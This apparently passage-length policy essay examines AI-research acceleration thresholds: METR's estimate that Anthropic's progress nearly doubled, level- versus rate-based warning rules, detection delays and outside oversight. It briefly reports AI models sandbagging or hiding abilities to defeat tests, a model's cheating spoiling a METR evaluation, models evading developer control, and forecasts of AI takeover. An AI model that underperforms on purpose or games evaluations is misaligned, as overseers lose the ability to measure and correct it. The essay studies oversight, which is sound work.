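| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| With other assumptions about the difficulty of test tasks | 1.1–2.9× |
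| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

If the uncertainty in the main analysis is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

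Those assumptions matter more, because METR's estimate ranges from almost no acceleration to almost a tripling depending on how it assumes task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't show which is right. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the top of the scale hardest to measure.

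METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which could make the comparison with them misleading.

Most of the METR team settled on roughly a twofold speed-up, based partly on evidence that isn't public. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and results that can be graded. METR was unsure how closely progress on these tasks tracks broader real-world ability.

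### Was AI the cause?

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster than before. Compute could still be a factor, because researchers also need it for experiments. Tadepalli argues that experimental compute explains much of the company's acceleration.

The role of staff in the speed-up is harder to assess, and Anthropic's employees did not agree on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

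METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. The 80 per cent figure is a subjective judgement, unlike the 1.9-fold figure, which others could recalculate if they had the scores.

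METR also saw informal Slack polls from October in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, on average. The median in Anthropic's March survey was about four. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even an accurate answer wouldn't establish how much faster the company was progressing. If employees work 12 times as fast, overall progress is about 1.6 times as fast by the reconstruction of Anthropic's calculation given earlier, but 2.9 times as fast by the central version of Greenblatt's model.

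### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would most want to see these to judge whether AI caused the speed-up and whether it will continue. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw all of it might still have disagreed with METR about what it meant.

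Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason to withhold details for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but it applies better to methods for improving algorithms than to a bare estimate of how much faster algorithms are improving.

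Readers can check some of this account themselves, because scores for released models are public and Anthropic's break in trend in late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index. They can also see how far METR's estimate moves when its assumptions change. But they mostly have to trust METR about what caused the acceleration, and METR says that readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

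Anthropic had arranged for METR to verify how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but withdrew the arrangement midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Does 1.9 count as double?

Anthropic's test compares its current pace with two baselines. One is the fastest pace it sustained without significant help from AI, measured over at least three model generations. METR's figure of 1.9 is just short of double, and its error range is far wider than the 0.1 difference.

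But METR used a slightly different baseline, the average pace over 19 months. If Anthropic had progressed 15 per cent faster than that average during three successive generations, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.65. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

The second baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect now without significant AI contributions, and METR's estimates fall further short of a doubling against this baseline. If the old pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, it contributes 0.72, so Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 without it. The current pace is only about 1.6 times that. For AI to double the pace while causing 80 per cent of the acceleration, Anthropic would have to be progressing about 2.7 times as fast as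 before.

This calculation treats a rough guess as an exact number. If progress without AI would by now be slightly slower than before, because good ideas had become harder to find, 1.9 would be enough to meet this part of the test. Still, the calculation shows why the pace can double, and AI can cause most of the acceleration, without the threshold being crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But Cotra's summary of the test mentions only the comparison with past progress, not the one with expected progress.

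The remaining conditions are less numerical:

- **AI as a plausible cause:** The policy asks only whether it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's estimate of 80 per cent easily satisfies this, even though it is uncertain.
- **Further acceleration:** The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, but the absence of an obstacle doesn't by itself make acceleration likely. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.
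- **Aggregate capabilities:** The policy refers to AI's capabilities overall, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. If models are improving more slowly at judgement and open-ended work, the overall speed-up is smaller.

On the published evidence, Anthropic was close to the threshold in October and may have been over it, but METR's central estimates don't clearly meet every condition. METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning.

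METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. METR didn't publish a forecast for the coming months.

### From "not yet" to "met"

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

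METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "about two" would have been a more informative description than "below two". Both are accurate, but a reader of the public version could have thought that the speed-up was well below two.

On 1 September, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. It said the model was well below its human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends." Readers can't tell from this wording whether the trend had already sped up. In the first week of November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

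A few days later, Anthropic made the two contrasting statements that Zinner describes. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, it said the model was probably below the threshold. In the filing dated one day later, it said the threshold had been met because of its overall pace and the models it expected to build.

Because the declaration rests partly on expected progress, it doesn't depend on whether the measured speed-up is 1.9 or 2.1. If Anthropic expects its next models to raise the speed-up well above two, it has met the threshold even if METR's main figure is correct. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but the public can't check whether those forecasts support the declaration.

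Anyone who read only the system card would have thought that Anthropic was still below the threshold. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) objects to the card's treatment of AI R&D under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here." A system card describes one model, so Anthropic could defend its statement as true of that model. But the company could easily have added that it expected to meet the threshold anyway.

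### How researchers responded

METR's findings changed some forecasts. Mowshowitz says that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a system card six weeks earlier. Since the public can't see the strongest evidence, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

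Cotra calls the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. If the acceleration compounds as the models improve, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold uplift and notes that this is surprisingly close to the Slack poll results. But METR gave those polls little weight, and the estimate assumes that AI caused the doubling.

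Linch (2026) gives an example of the gap between research speed and results in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. The physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. But Linch overstates METR's finding by attributing almost all of the acceleration to AI.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who revised their views or issued warnings after the assessment. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, predicted very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts go well beyond METR's evidence, since they depend on the acceleration continuing and on AI becoming good at the work METR found it couldn't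 yet do alone.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less alarming explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) on LessWrong. In 2024, the capability scores of the industry's best models began to rise about twice as fast, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. When nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, the change was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration that year.

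Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025 instead, and as far as the sparse data show, it then stayed at the higher rate. Each company doubled its pace once, at different times, so the industry as a whole didn't double twice and become four times as fast. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't be the same one-off gain from training models to reason, a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

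This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but not its view that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration. If it is correct, the threshold in Anthropic's test could also rise, because a faster pace that lasted for three model generations without significant help from AI would become the new historical baseline.

Readers can't yet tell from the public record whether AI caused the acceleration, because METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. The pace of improvement in later models could help answer this. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its pace should stay at about twice the old one, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving the acceleration and the effect compounds, the pace should rise further as researchers use each new model. A steady pace would be harder to interpret, since it could also mean that AI was offsetting the growing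 difficulty of finding new ideas.

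## Which kind of threshold warns earlier, and which errs less?

A rate-based threshold usually warns earlier if progress speeds up while dangerous abilities are still a couple of years away. A level-based threshold warns earlier if the danger is already close, and it is the only one that works if progress never speeds up. A measurement error usually makes a level-based threshold trigger some months early or late, but it can determine whether a rate-based threshold triggers at all.

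### When the pace doubles every six months

Suppose a company has been progressing steadily, and then its pace starts to double every six months. Count a year of progress at the old pace as one normal year. After t years of this, the company is moving 4^t times as fast as before and has made (4^t − 1) / ln 4 normal years of progress.

| Event | Months since the speed-up began | Pace | Normal years of progress made |
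|---|---|---|---|
| Pace reaches 2× | 6 | 2× | 0.7 |
| Gain over the last 12 months reaches twice the old yearly gain | 11 | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Pace reaches 5× | 14 | 5× | 2.9 |
| Pace has been above 5× for six months | 20 | 10× | 6.5 |

The company crosses the 5× line only eight months after the 2× line, but it makes more than two normal years of progress in between. Confirming that the faster pace has lasted takes six more months, during which the company makes another 3.6 normal years of progress because the pace keeps rising.

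A company can't measure its pace at a single instant, so it has to compare scores over some period. With a 12-month comparison, the 2× rule fires after 11 months instead of six, because the comparison includes some progress from before the speed-up. Forethought's shorter measure, a year's progress in six months, would fire after about nine months, but a lucky result could set it off more easily.

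Whether a level rule or a rate rule fires first depends on how far models were from the danger mark at the start. If the mark was one year away at the normal pace of progress, models reach it after seven and a half months, before the 12-month comparison shows a doubling. If it was three years away at that pace, models reach it after 14 months, and the rate rule fires three months earlier.

A company could also set an alert below the danger mark, as Google does. An alert set one year of normal progress below the three-year mark would give 12 months' notice at the old pace. On the accelerating path, it would go off after 11.5 months and give less than three months' notice, about as much as the rate rule gives.

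### Sudden jumps and steady progress

If the pace goes from 1× to 5× overnight, the 12-month comparison takes three months to show a doubling. By then the company has made as much progress as it would in 1.25 years at the normal pace. A capability threshold set one year of normal progress away would trigger slightly earlier, after about ten weeks.

A company might instead release one unusually strong model and then return to its old pace. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. A jump that size raises the 12-month gain to only about 1.4 times normal, so a 2× rule doesn't fire. But the jump could carry the model past a danger threshold, and a level rule would then fire as soon as testers had examined it. If the jump were worth a full year of progress, the 2× rule would fire too, and it could stay on for most of a year after the pace returned to normal.

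Steady progress never triggers a rate rule. If a capability level is three years away at the normal pace, models reach it in three years, and a company that relies only on a rate rule gets no warning.

### How long a doubling stays hidden

Anthropic's capability scores used to rise by about 13.6 points a year. If the pace doubled, its best model would score 3.4 points above the old trend after three months and 6.8 points above it after six.

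The 95 per cent intervals for Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 extend about four points below their central scores. The gap between the faster trend and the old line passes four points after about three and a half months. The score of a model on the faster trend could therefore still be consistent with the old line after three months, but probably not after six. Anthropic has been releasing a strong new model roughly every two months, so the first one clearly above the old line might come out in the fourth month.

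One model above the line doesn't show that the pace has doubled, because it could be a one-off jump. A company at double pace would need about five months to get as far above the line as Mythos Preview was. It would need another three and a half months for its models to be clearly above where a single jump would have left them. Confirming the doubling would therefore take eight or nine months, during which the company would make about 17 months of normal progress. Assessors who can see scores for unreleased models may be able to decide sooner.

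METR's time horizons show an even longer delay. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's early 2026 update, puts their growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. METR had seen signs of a change earlier, but its main estimate took about two years to reflect it. The essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but Kinniment and colleagues still found roughly tenfold yearly growth in November 2026.

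Even then, it is unclear from the figures whether the pace had doubled. On a logarithmic scale, tenfold growth is 2.1 times as fast as threefold growth but only 1.9 times as fast as METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months, so rounding alone could determine whether a 2× rule was triggered.

Anthropic may also have been late to declare the threshold met. METR found it plausible that the company's pace had already doubled by mid-July. If so, Anthropic made about eight months' worth of normal progress between then and its declaration in November.

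### Is OpenAI's fivefold line too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong essay from May 2026, argues that both halves of OpenAI's Critical threshold would be met too late. The capability half is met when a model counts as a superhuman research scientist, but by then it can already do AI research better than the best people. The speed half requires a model to cause progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months." If that means six months, the essay estimates that about three years' worth of progress would build up before the threshold was met.

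The estimate assumes that the pace stops rising at 5×. Six months at that pace equal 2.5 normal years of progress, which leaves about half a year's worth for the run-up. The run-up would add that little only if the company went from normal speed to 5× in about ten weeks. If the pace doubled every six months, the run-up alone would add 2.9 normal years, for a total of 5.4 years if the pace levelled off at 5× or 6.5 if it kept rising. The essay's figure is therefore low for a gradual acceleration, especially if the pace keeps rising past 5×, as the essay predicts.

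But this delay applies only to the speed half of the threshold. A superhuman research scientist could trigger a halt much sooner, though OpenAI doesn't name a benchmark or method for recognising one.

The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement and warns that a fivefold acceleration might fall within the uncertainty of existing measurements. It cites, for example, Epoch AI's older estimate of algorithmic progress, in which the halving time could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

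That interval is wide, but a fivefold change would probably still be detectable. Suppose a company estimated its pace before and after a speed-up, each time with this much uncertainty and with independent errors. The ratio of the two estimates would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. If the measured ratio were 5, the true ratio would probably be between 2.2 and 11, so progress would clearly have sped up. With a measured ratio of 2, the true ratio would probably be between 0.9 and 4.5, so progress might not have sped up at all.

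The essay's two complaints conflict. It contrasts OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's lower one of 2×, which would warn earlier but is harder to distinguish from noise.

### A halt at two months

The essay proposes a level-based threshold instead. OpenAI would have to halt when an independent body judged that the 50 per cent time horizon of its models had passed two months. The essay assumes that a good researcher working without AI takes about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. It calls the exact number somewhat arbitrary, but a company could commit to it in advance.

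Even this concrete proposal leaves unclear whether "two months" means full-time work, about 330 hours, or calendar time, about 1,460 hours. METR times people while they work, so 330 hours seems the better reading. Public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. If that figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 330 hours in about 13 months, around the end of 2027. Using calendar time would delay the halt by almost eight months. In May, the essay expressed hope for roughly two years of preparation time.

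The proposed line is far beyond what current tests can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in a May 2026 notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. The line is about 20 times that limit, and 12 times the horizon that models have since reached on harder tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers also need tasks shorter and longer than the line, including some that take people three or four months.

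A set of 50 two-month tasks would cost more than $10 million at the rates given in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Time may be a bigger problem than money, because testers would have about a year to invent the tasks and have people complete them.

The company would also have to decide how to treat uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If estimates near two months were equally uncertain, a company that had to halt once it couldn't rule out a two-month horizon would stop about nine months earlier than one that used the central estimate. A company that waited until it was confident the horizon had reached two months would stop about four months later than the one using the central estimate.

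A model with a two-month horizon on checkable tasks might still be unable to write the paper, since a researcher also has to find a worthwhile question and persuade reviewers that the answer matters. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. The halt could therefore come well before models can do independent research.

A capability threshold set at a time horizon of two months could also come too late to catch an acceleration. Anthropic declared its speed threshold met when public models had a time horizon of 27 hours, about a year before they would reach two months at the current rate.

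### Why tests notice a crossing late

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how testers find out that an AI system has passed a danger threshold. They put all dangers on one scale and assumed that tests never show more danger than there is. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed, so any error makes it too low.

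Let k be the sensitivity of the tests and x the distance by which the system has passed the mark. If the tests are equally sensitive everywhere on the scale, then:

Chance that testers have noticed = 1 − e^(−kx)

In the paper's example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the mark is at 5, and AI systems become one unit more dangerous at each time step. When testers notice the crossing, they do so on average 0.5 steps late with sensitive tests and 1.5 steps late with tests a quarter as sensitive. With the less sensitive tests, they have a just under 10 per cent chance of never noticing it.

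Gaps in testing above the mark make this much worse. If testing becomes very weak beyond level 6, testers using the less sensitive tests have a 40 per cent chance of never noticing the crossing. Testers using the more sensitive tests still notice it about 90 per cent of the time, because those tests work well between levels 5 and 6. But if the mark lies where testing has become weak, the chance of missing the crossing is above 80 per cent with either kind of test.

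AI research seems closest to this last case, since Anthropic's research tasks stopped at 40 hours of human work, far below its level threshold.

Bova and colleagues give several reasons why tests may be least reliable when they are most needed. Competition encourages companies to spend less time on testing, and rapid progress leaves less time to build harder tests. Some models may deliberately underperform. Danger may also rise suddenly after years of slow growth, so past results are a poor guide to which tests will be needed. People facing a deadline can dismiss even a prompt warning as a false alarm.

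Putting every test near the danger mark wouldn't solve the problem either, because testers would see little of the trend towards the mark and might be unprepared when models reached it. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

Their model leaves out false alarms, though they acknowledge that real tests can produce them. A comparison of levels and speeds has to include both kinds of error.

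### Errors in the level and errors in the speed

METR's estimates of how long people need for its tasks are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for this. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same.

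A smaller measurement error doesn't necessarily make a rate rule more reliable. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a level rule would fire about four months early or late if the horizon estimate were off by a factor of 2.3. But if that doubling time were off by 10 per cent, the speed-up over METR's old seven-month doubling time could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2 times, so a 2× rule might or might not fire.

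When progress is fast, an error in measuring the capability level makes less difference to the date at which models reach a threshold. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated that a tenfold error in the measured time horizon would shift the date at which models reached a given horizon by about two years. At today's faster pace, the shift would be about one year.

A company that wanted a level based on reliable performance would face a further dispute over how to measure it. An online essay, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's horizons at 80 per cent success are about ten times too long, because the calculation ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that these horizons should perhaps be about 20 per cent longer, though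 this estimate is very uncertain. The essay also argues that METR's data can't show whether progress is steady or accelerating, a distinction on which a rate rule depends.

Both kinds of rule can give a false alarm when long tasks are scarce. *How to game the METR plot* notes that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. It adds that AI companies train their models on tasks of this kind. A company could therefore appear to cross a capability level, or to speed up, because its training happened to suit a few tasks.

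Other errors affect only rate rules. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a company's baseline period falls within the easier range, its baseline pace will look too fast, and the company may miss a later acceleration.

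Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every existing measure of AI capability has uneven units of this kind.

Rate rules also need enough past data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It detected no speed-up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. This was too little to detect a change reliably, so progress there may still have sped up.

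### Which kind warns first

The table uses the 12-month comparison and a 2× rule, and it assumes accurate scores. Noisy scores would make both rules less reliable.

| Condition | Which warns first |
|---|---|
| Progress is steady | Level; the rate rule never fires |
| Pace doubles every six months, and the danger mark is less than about 1.9 normal years away | Level |
| Pace doubles every six months, and the mark is further away | Rate |
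| Pace jumps to 5× overnight | Level if the mark is less than 1.25 normal years away; otherwise rate |
| One jump worth less than a year of progress, then the old pace | Level, if the jump crosses the mark; the rate rule doesn't fire |
| Nobody has identified the danger or built a test for it | Rate, if progress speeds up |
| Tests stop well below the mark | Rate, if harder benchmarks still show the speed-up |

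### Combining them with "or" and "and"

A company can act when either rule fires or wait until both do. In the example where the pace doubles every six months and the capability level is three years away at the normal pace, a company that needs only one rule to fire gets its warning after 11 months, and one that needs both gets it after 14. If progress is steady, the first company gets its warning when models reach the level, but the second never gets one.

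The choice also changes how often the company is wrong. Suppose that when there is no danger, the level rule gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time and the rate rule 40 per cent, close to the average that Ho and colleagues found in their simulations of steady progress. When there is a real danger, the level rule misses it 30 per cent of the time and the rate rule 20 per cent. Apart from the 40 per cent, these figures are invented. If the errors are independent, the results are:

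| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Level only | 10% | 30% |
| Rate only | 40% | 20% |
| Level or rate | 46% | 6% |
| Level and rate | 4% | 44% |

In practice the two rules' errors will overlap, because saturated benchmarks or a model that hides its abilities can cause both rules to fail at once. If the errors overlapped completely, combining the rules with "or" would miss 20 per cent of dangers, as many as the rate rule alone, and combining them with "and" would give false alarms 10 per cent of the time, as often as the level rule alone.

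The two combinations suit different responses. If a company initially sees a 10 per cent chance of danger and the two rules err independently, an "or" alarm raises that chance to about 18 per cent and an "and" alarm raises it to about 61 per cent. The "or" alarm might justify more tests and faster work on safeguards, and the "and" alarm might justify something as drastic as a halt. But a company that waited for both rules before building safeguards would lose the time the earlier warning could have given it.

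OpenAI and Anthropic both set thresholds that can be met by either a capability level or a speed of progress. OpenAI responds to either with a halt, so a false alarm would be very disruptive, which may help explain why its thresholds for both are so high.

The speed half of Anthropic's threshold is met only if four conditions are all true, counting its two baselines separately. If all four are true and Anthropic has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising each one, it will recognise all four only about 66 per cent of the time. Adding the second baseline in July 2026 therefore made false alarms less likely but increased the chance of missing a real acceleration.

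## Can a threshold bind companies that measure themselves?

AI companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. Outsiders could make that decision for many capability levels, because a tester with good access to a model can find out what it can do. They would also need the company's records of its research, computing power and staff to judge its speed of progress. The law now requires large developers to publish thresholds and keep to them, but lets each company choose its own. In 2026 several groups proposed common limits for the whole industry, but few of these proposals would cap speed directly.

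### Who makes the finding

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it chose in advance and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group. The group can find that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. The scores don't bind the group, because its finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible." Employees can ask for a summary of the results and report suspected violations.

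Companies that measure themselves sometimes report findings that go against their own interests. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a day after reaching that conclusion. The finding delayed OpenAI's own research. In November, Anthropic declared that its AI R&D threshold had been met. But outsiders see only the findings that companies announce, so these cases can't show how often companies miss or avoid such findings.

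OpenAI's self-improvement category has had less outside scrutiny than the others. The GPT-5.5 system card listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging, but none for self-improvement. Those evaluators included the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. Critics objected that OpenAI was certifying itself in a category where a Critical finding would stop its development.

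Outside testing has changed that only in part. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in July, but the model's cheating spoiled the measurement. Even a clean result would not have settled whether the model met OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI still decides that. In August, OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed, but it didn't name them or offer them a say in its findings.

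### What an outsider would need to see

An outside laboratory could repeat OpenAI's debugging test without knowing anything about the company, if it had the problems, the model and enough computing power. A second laboratory could then check the first one's result. However, outsiders may underestimate what the model can do, because they often have less time and weaker software to run it with.

Testers can't assess some capability levels from the model alone. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, depends on a model's impact on "every OpenAI researcher." The same is true of Anthropic's question of whether AI could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost. A company that wanted outsiders to check its threshold would do better to define it by tasks than by jobs.

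Outsiders can at least track the speed of progress through the scores of released models, but they may see a change late. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, while Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a higher trend line. Outsiders also can't tell from scores what caused a change, or how fast the company would have moved without AI. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to form a view on those questions, and readers can't repeat its work.

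Anthropic's rule on showing an outside reviewer a nearly unredacted risk report doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only after Anthropic has found that a model has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly finds that a model is below the threshold, the rule doesn't require the outside review that might have caught the mistake. Anthropic has gone further than the rule requires, since METR reviewed its reports before Anthropic had declared any crossing.

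Both companies have reasons for keeping control. Anthropic says that some of what it withholds could speed up other developers. OpenAI promises outside tests of its safeguards only "if high quality third-party testing is available," which suggests a shortage of qualified testers. Anthropic's reason is stronger for speed than for capability levels, because a rival can learn little about how to build a model from its test score, but the records behind a speed-up may describe the methods that caused it.

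### If a competitor goes first

OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that such a system raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own caution can achieve.

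When the clause appeared in April 2025, Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium risk." Safety and security experts disagreed about the new framework as a whole.

The argument works best for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, blocking the same help in OpenAI's model protects fewer people. The argument works badly for self-improvement, because much of that danger comes from what happens inside each company. If a rival can no longer oversee its own accelerating research, it is no safer for OpenAI to lose oversight too. If OpenAI applied the condition about overall risk strictly, it could rarely use the clause for self-improvement.

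The clause is also harder to apply to a speed than to a level. OpenAI could test a rival's released model, but it would need records that no competitor is likely to share in order to confirm that a rival was progressing at five times the 2024 pace. Anthropic has the same problem with its promises that depend on competitors, because it has to know what they have built and how well they protect it.

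### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Companies send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, by default every three months.

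SB 53 neither sets nor requires a threshold for AI R&D. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, but not fast research as such. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a false statement about whether a company is following its framework. The penalty gives a precise threshold some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to prefer vague ones, since it is hard to prove that a company ignored a threshold defined only as "substantial" acceleration.

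New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and it likewise requires large developers to write and follow their own frameworks. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The Act lets each company choose its own AI R&D threshold.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign it commit to defining risk tiers by what models can do and estimating when they will reach the next tier. The tiers are capability levels, but a company needs some estimate of the speed of progress to forecast the dates. The code lists loss of control among the risks to assess and the automation of AI research among the capabilities to consider. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company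 searches and can't find anyone qualified. The code is built around models that companies put on the European market, so it is a poor fit for models they keep for their own research.

OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical self-improvement is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the separate document it wrote to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI says the framework also covers practices the law doesn't require, so it is unclear whether a regulator could enforce the promise.

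Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." How much the audits add to oversight of AI R&D will depend on whether auditors see research records as well as models.

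### Thresholds for a whole industry

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't specify a limit on the pace.

IFP proposes an if-then version of "pacing". The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Once a company passed a threshold, it would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, defences or deploying existing AI. IFP sets no numbers and leaves open whether a threshold should apply to research above a certain speed or to research on particular capabilities. Progress under such a scheme might still be much faster than today's. Like Painter, IFP hopes that people who disagree about how far automation will go can agree on what to do if it reaches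 a threshold.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more concrete in *How to pace the US frontier*. It sets out four options, meant to be taken roughly in order, though it would choose only one of the middle two.

| Option | Example | What auditors would check | What it caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Use of computing power | Level and rate, since models stop improving |
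| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | Use of computing power; what the company publishes | Rate, indirectly |
| Limit on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Whether an AI system's work counts as AI research | Level of the research models, which slows the rate |
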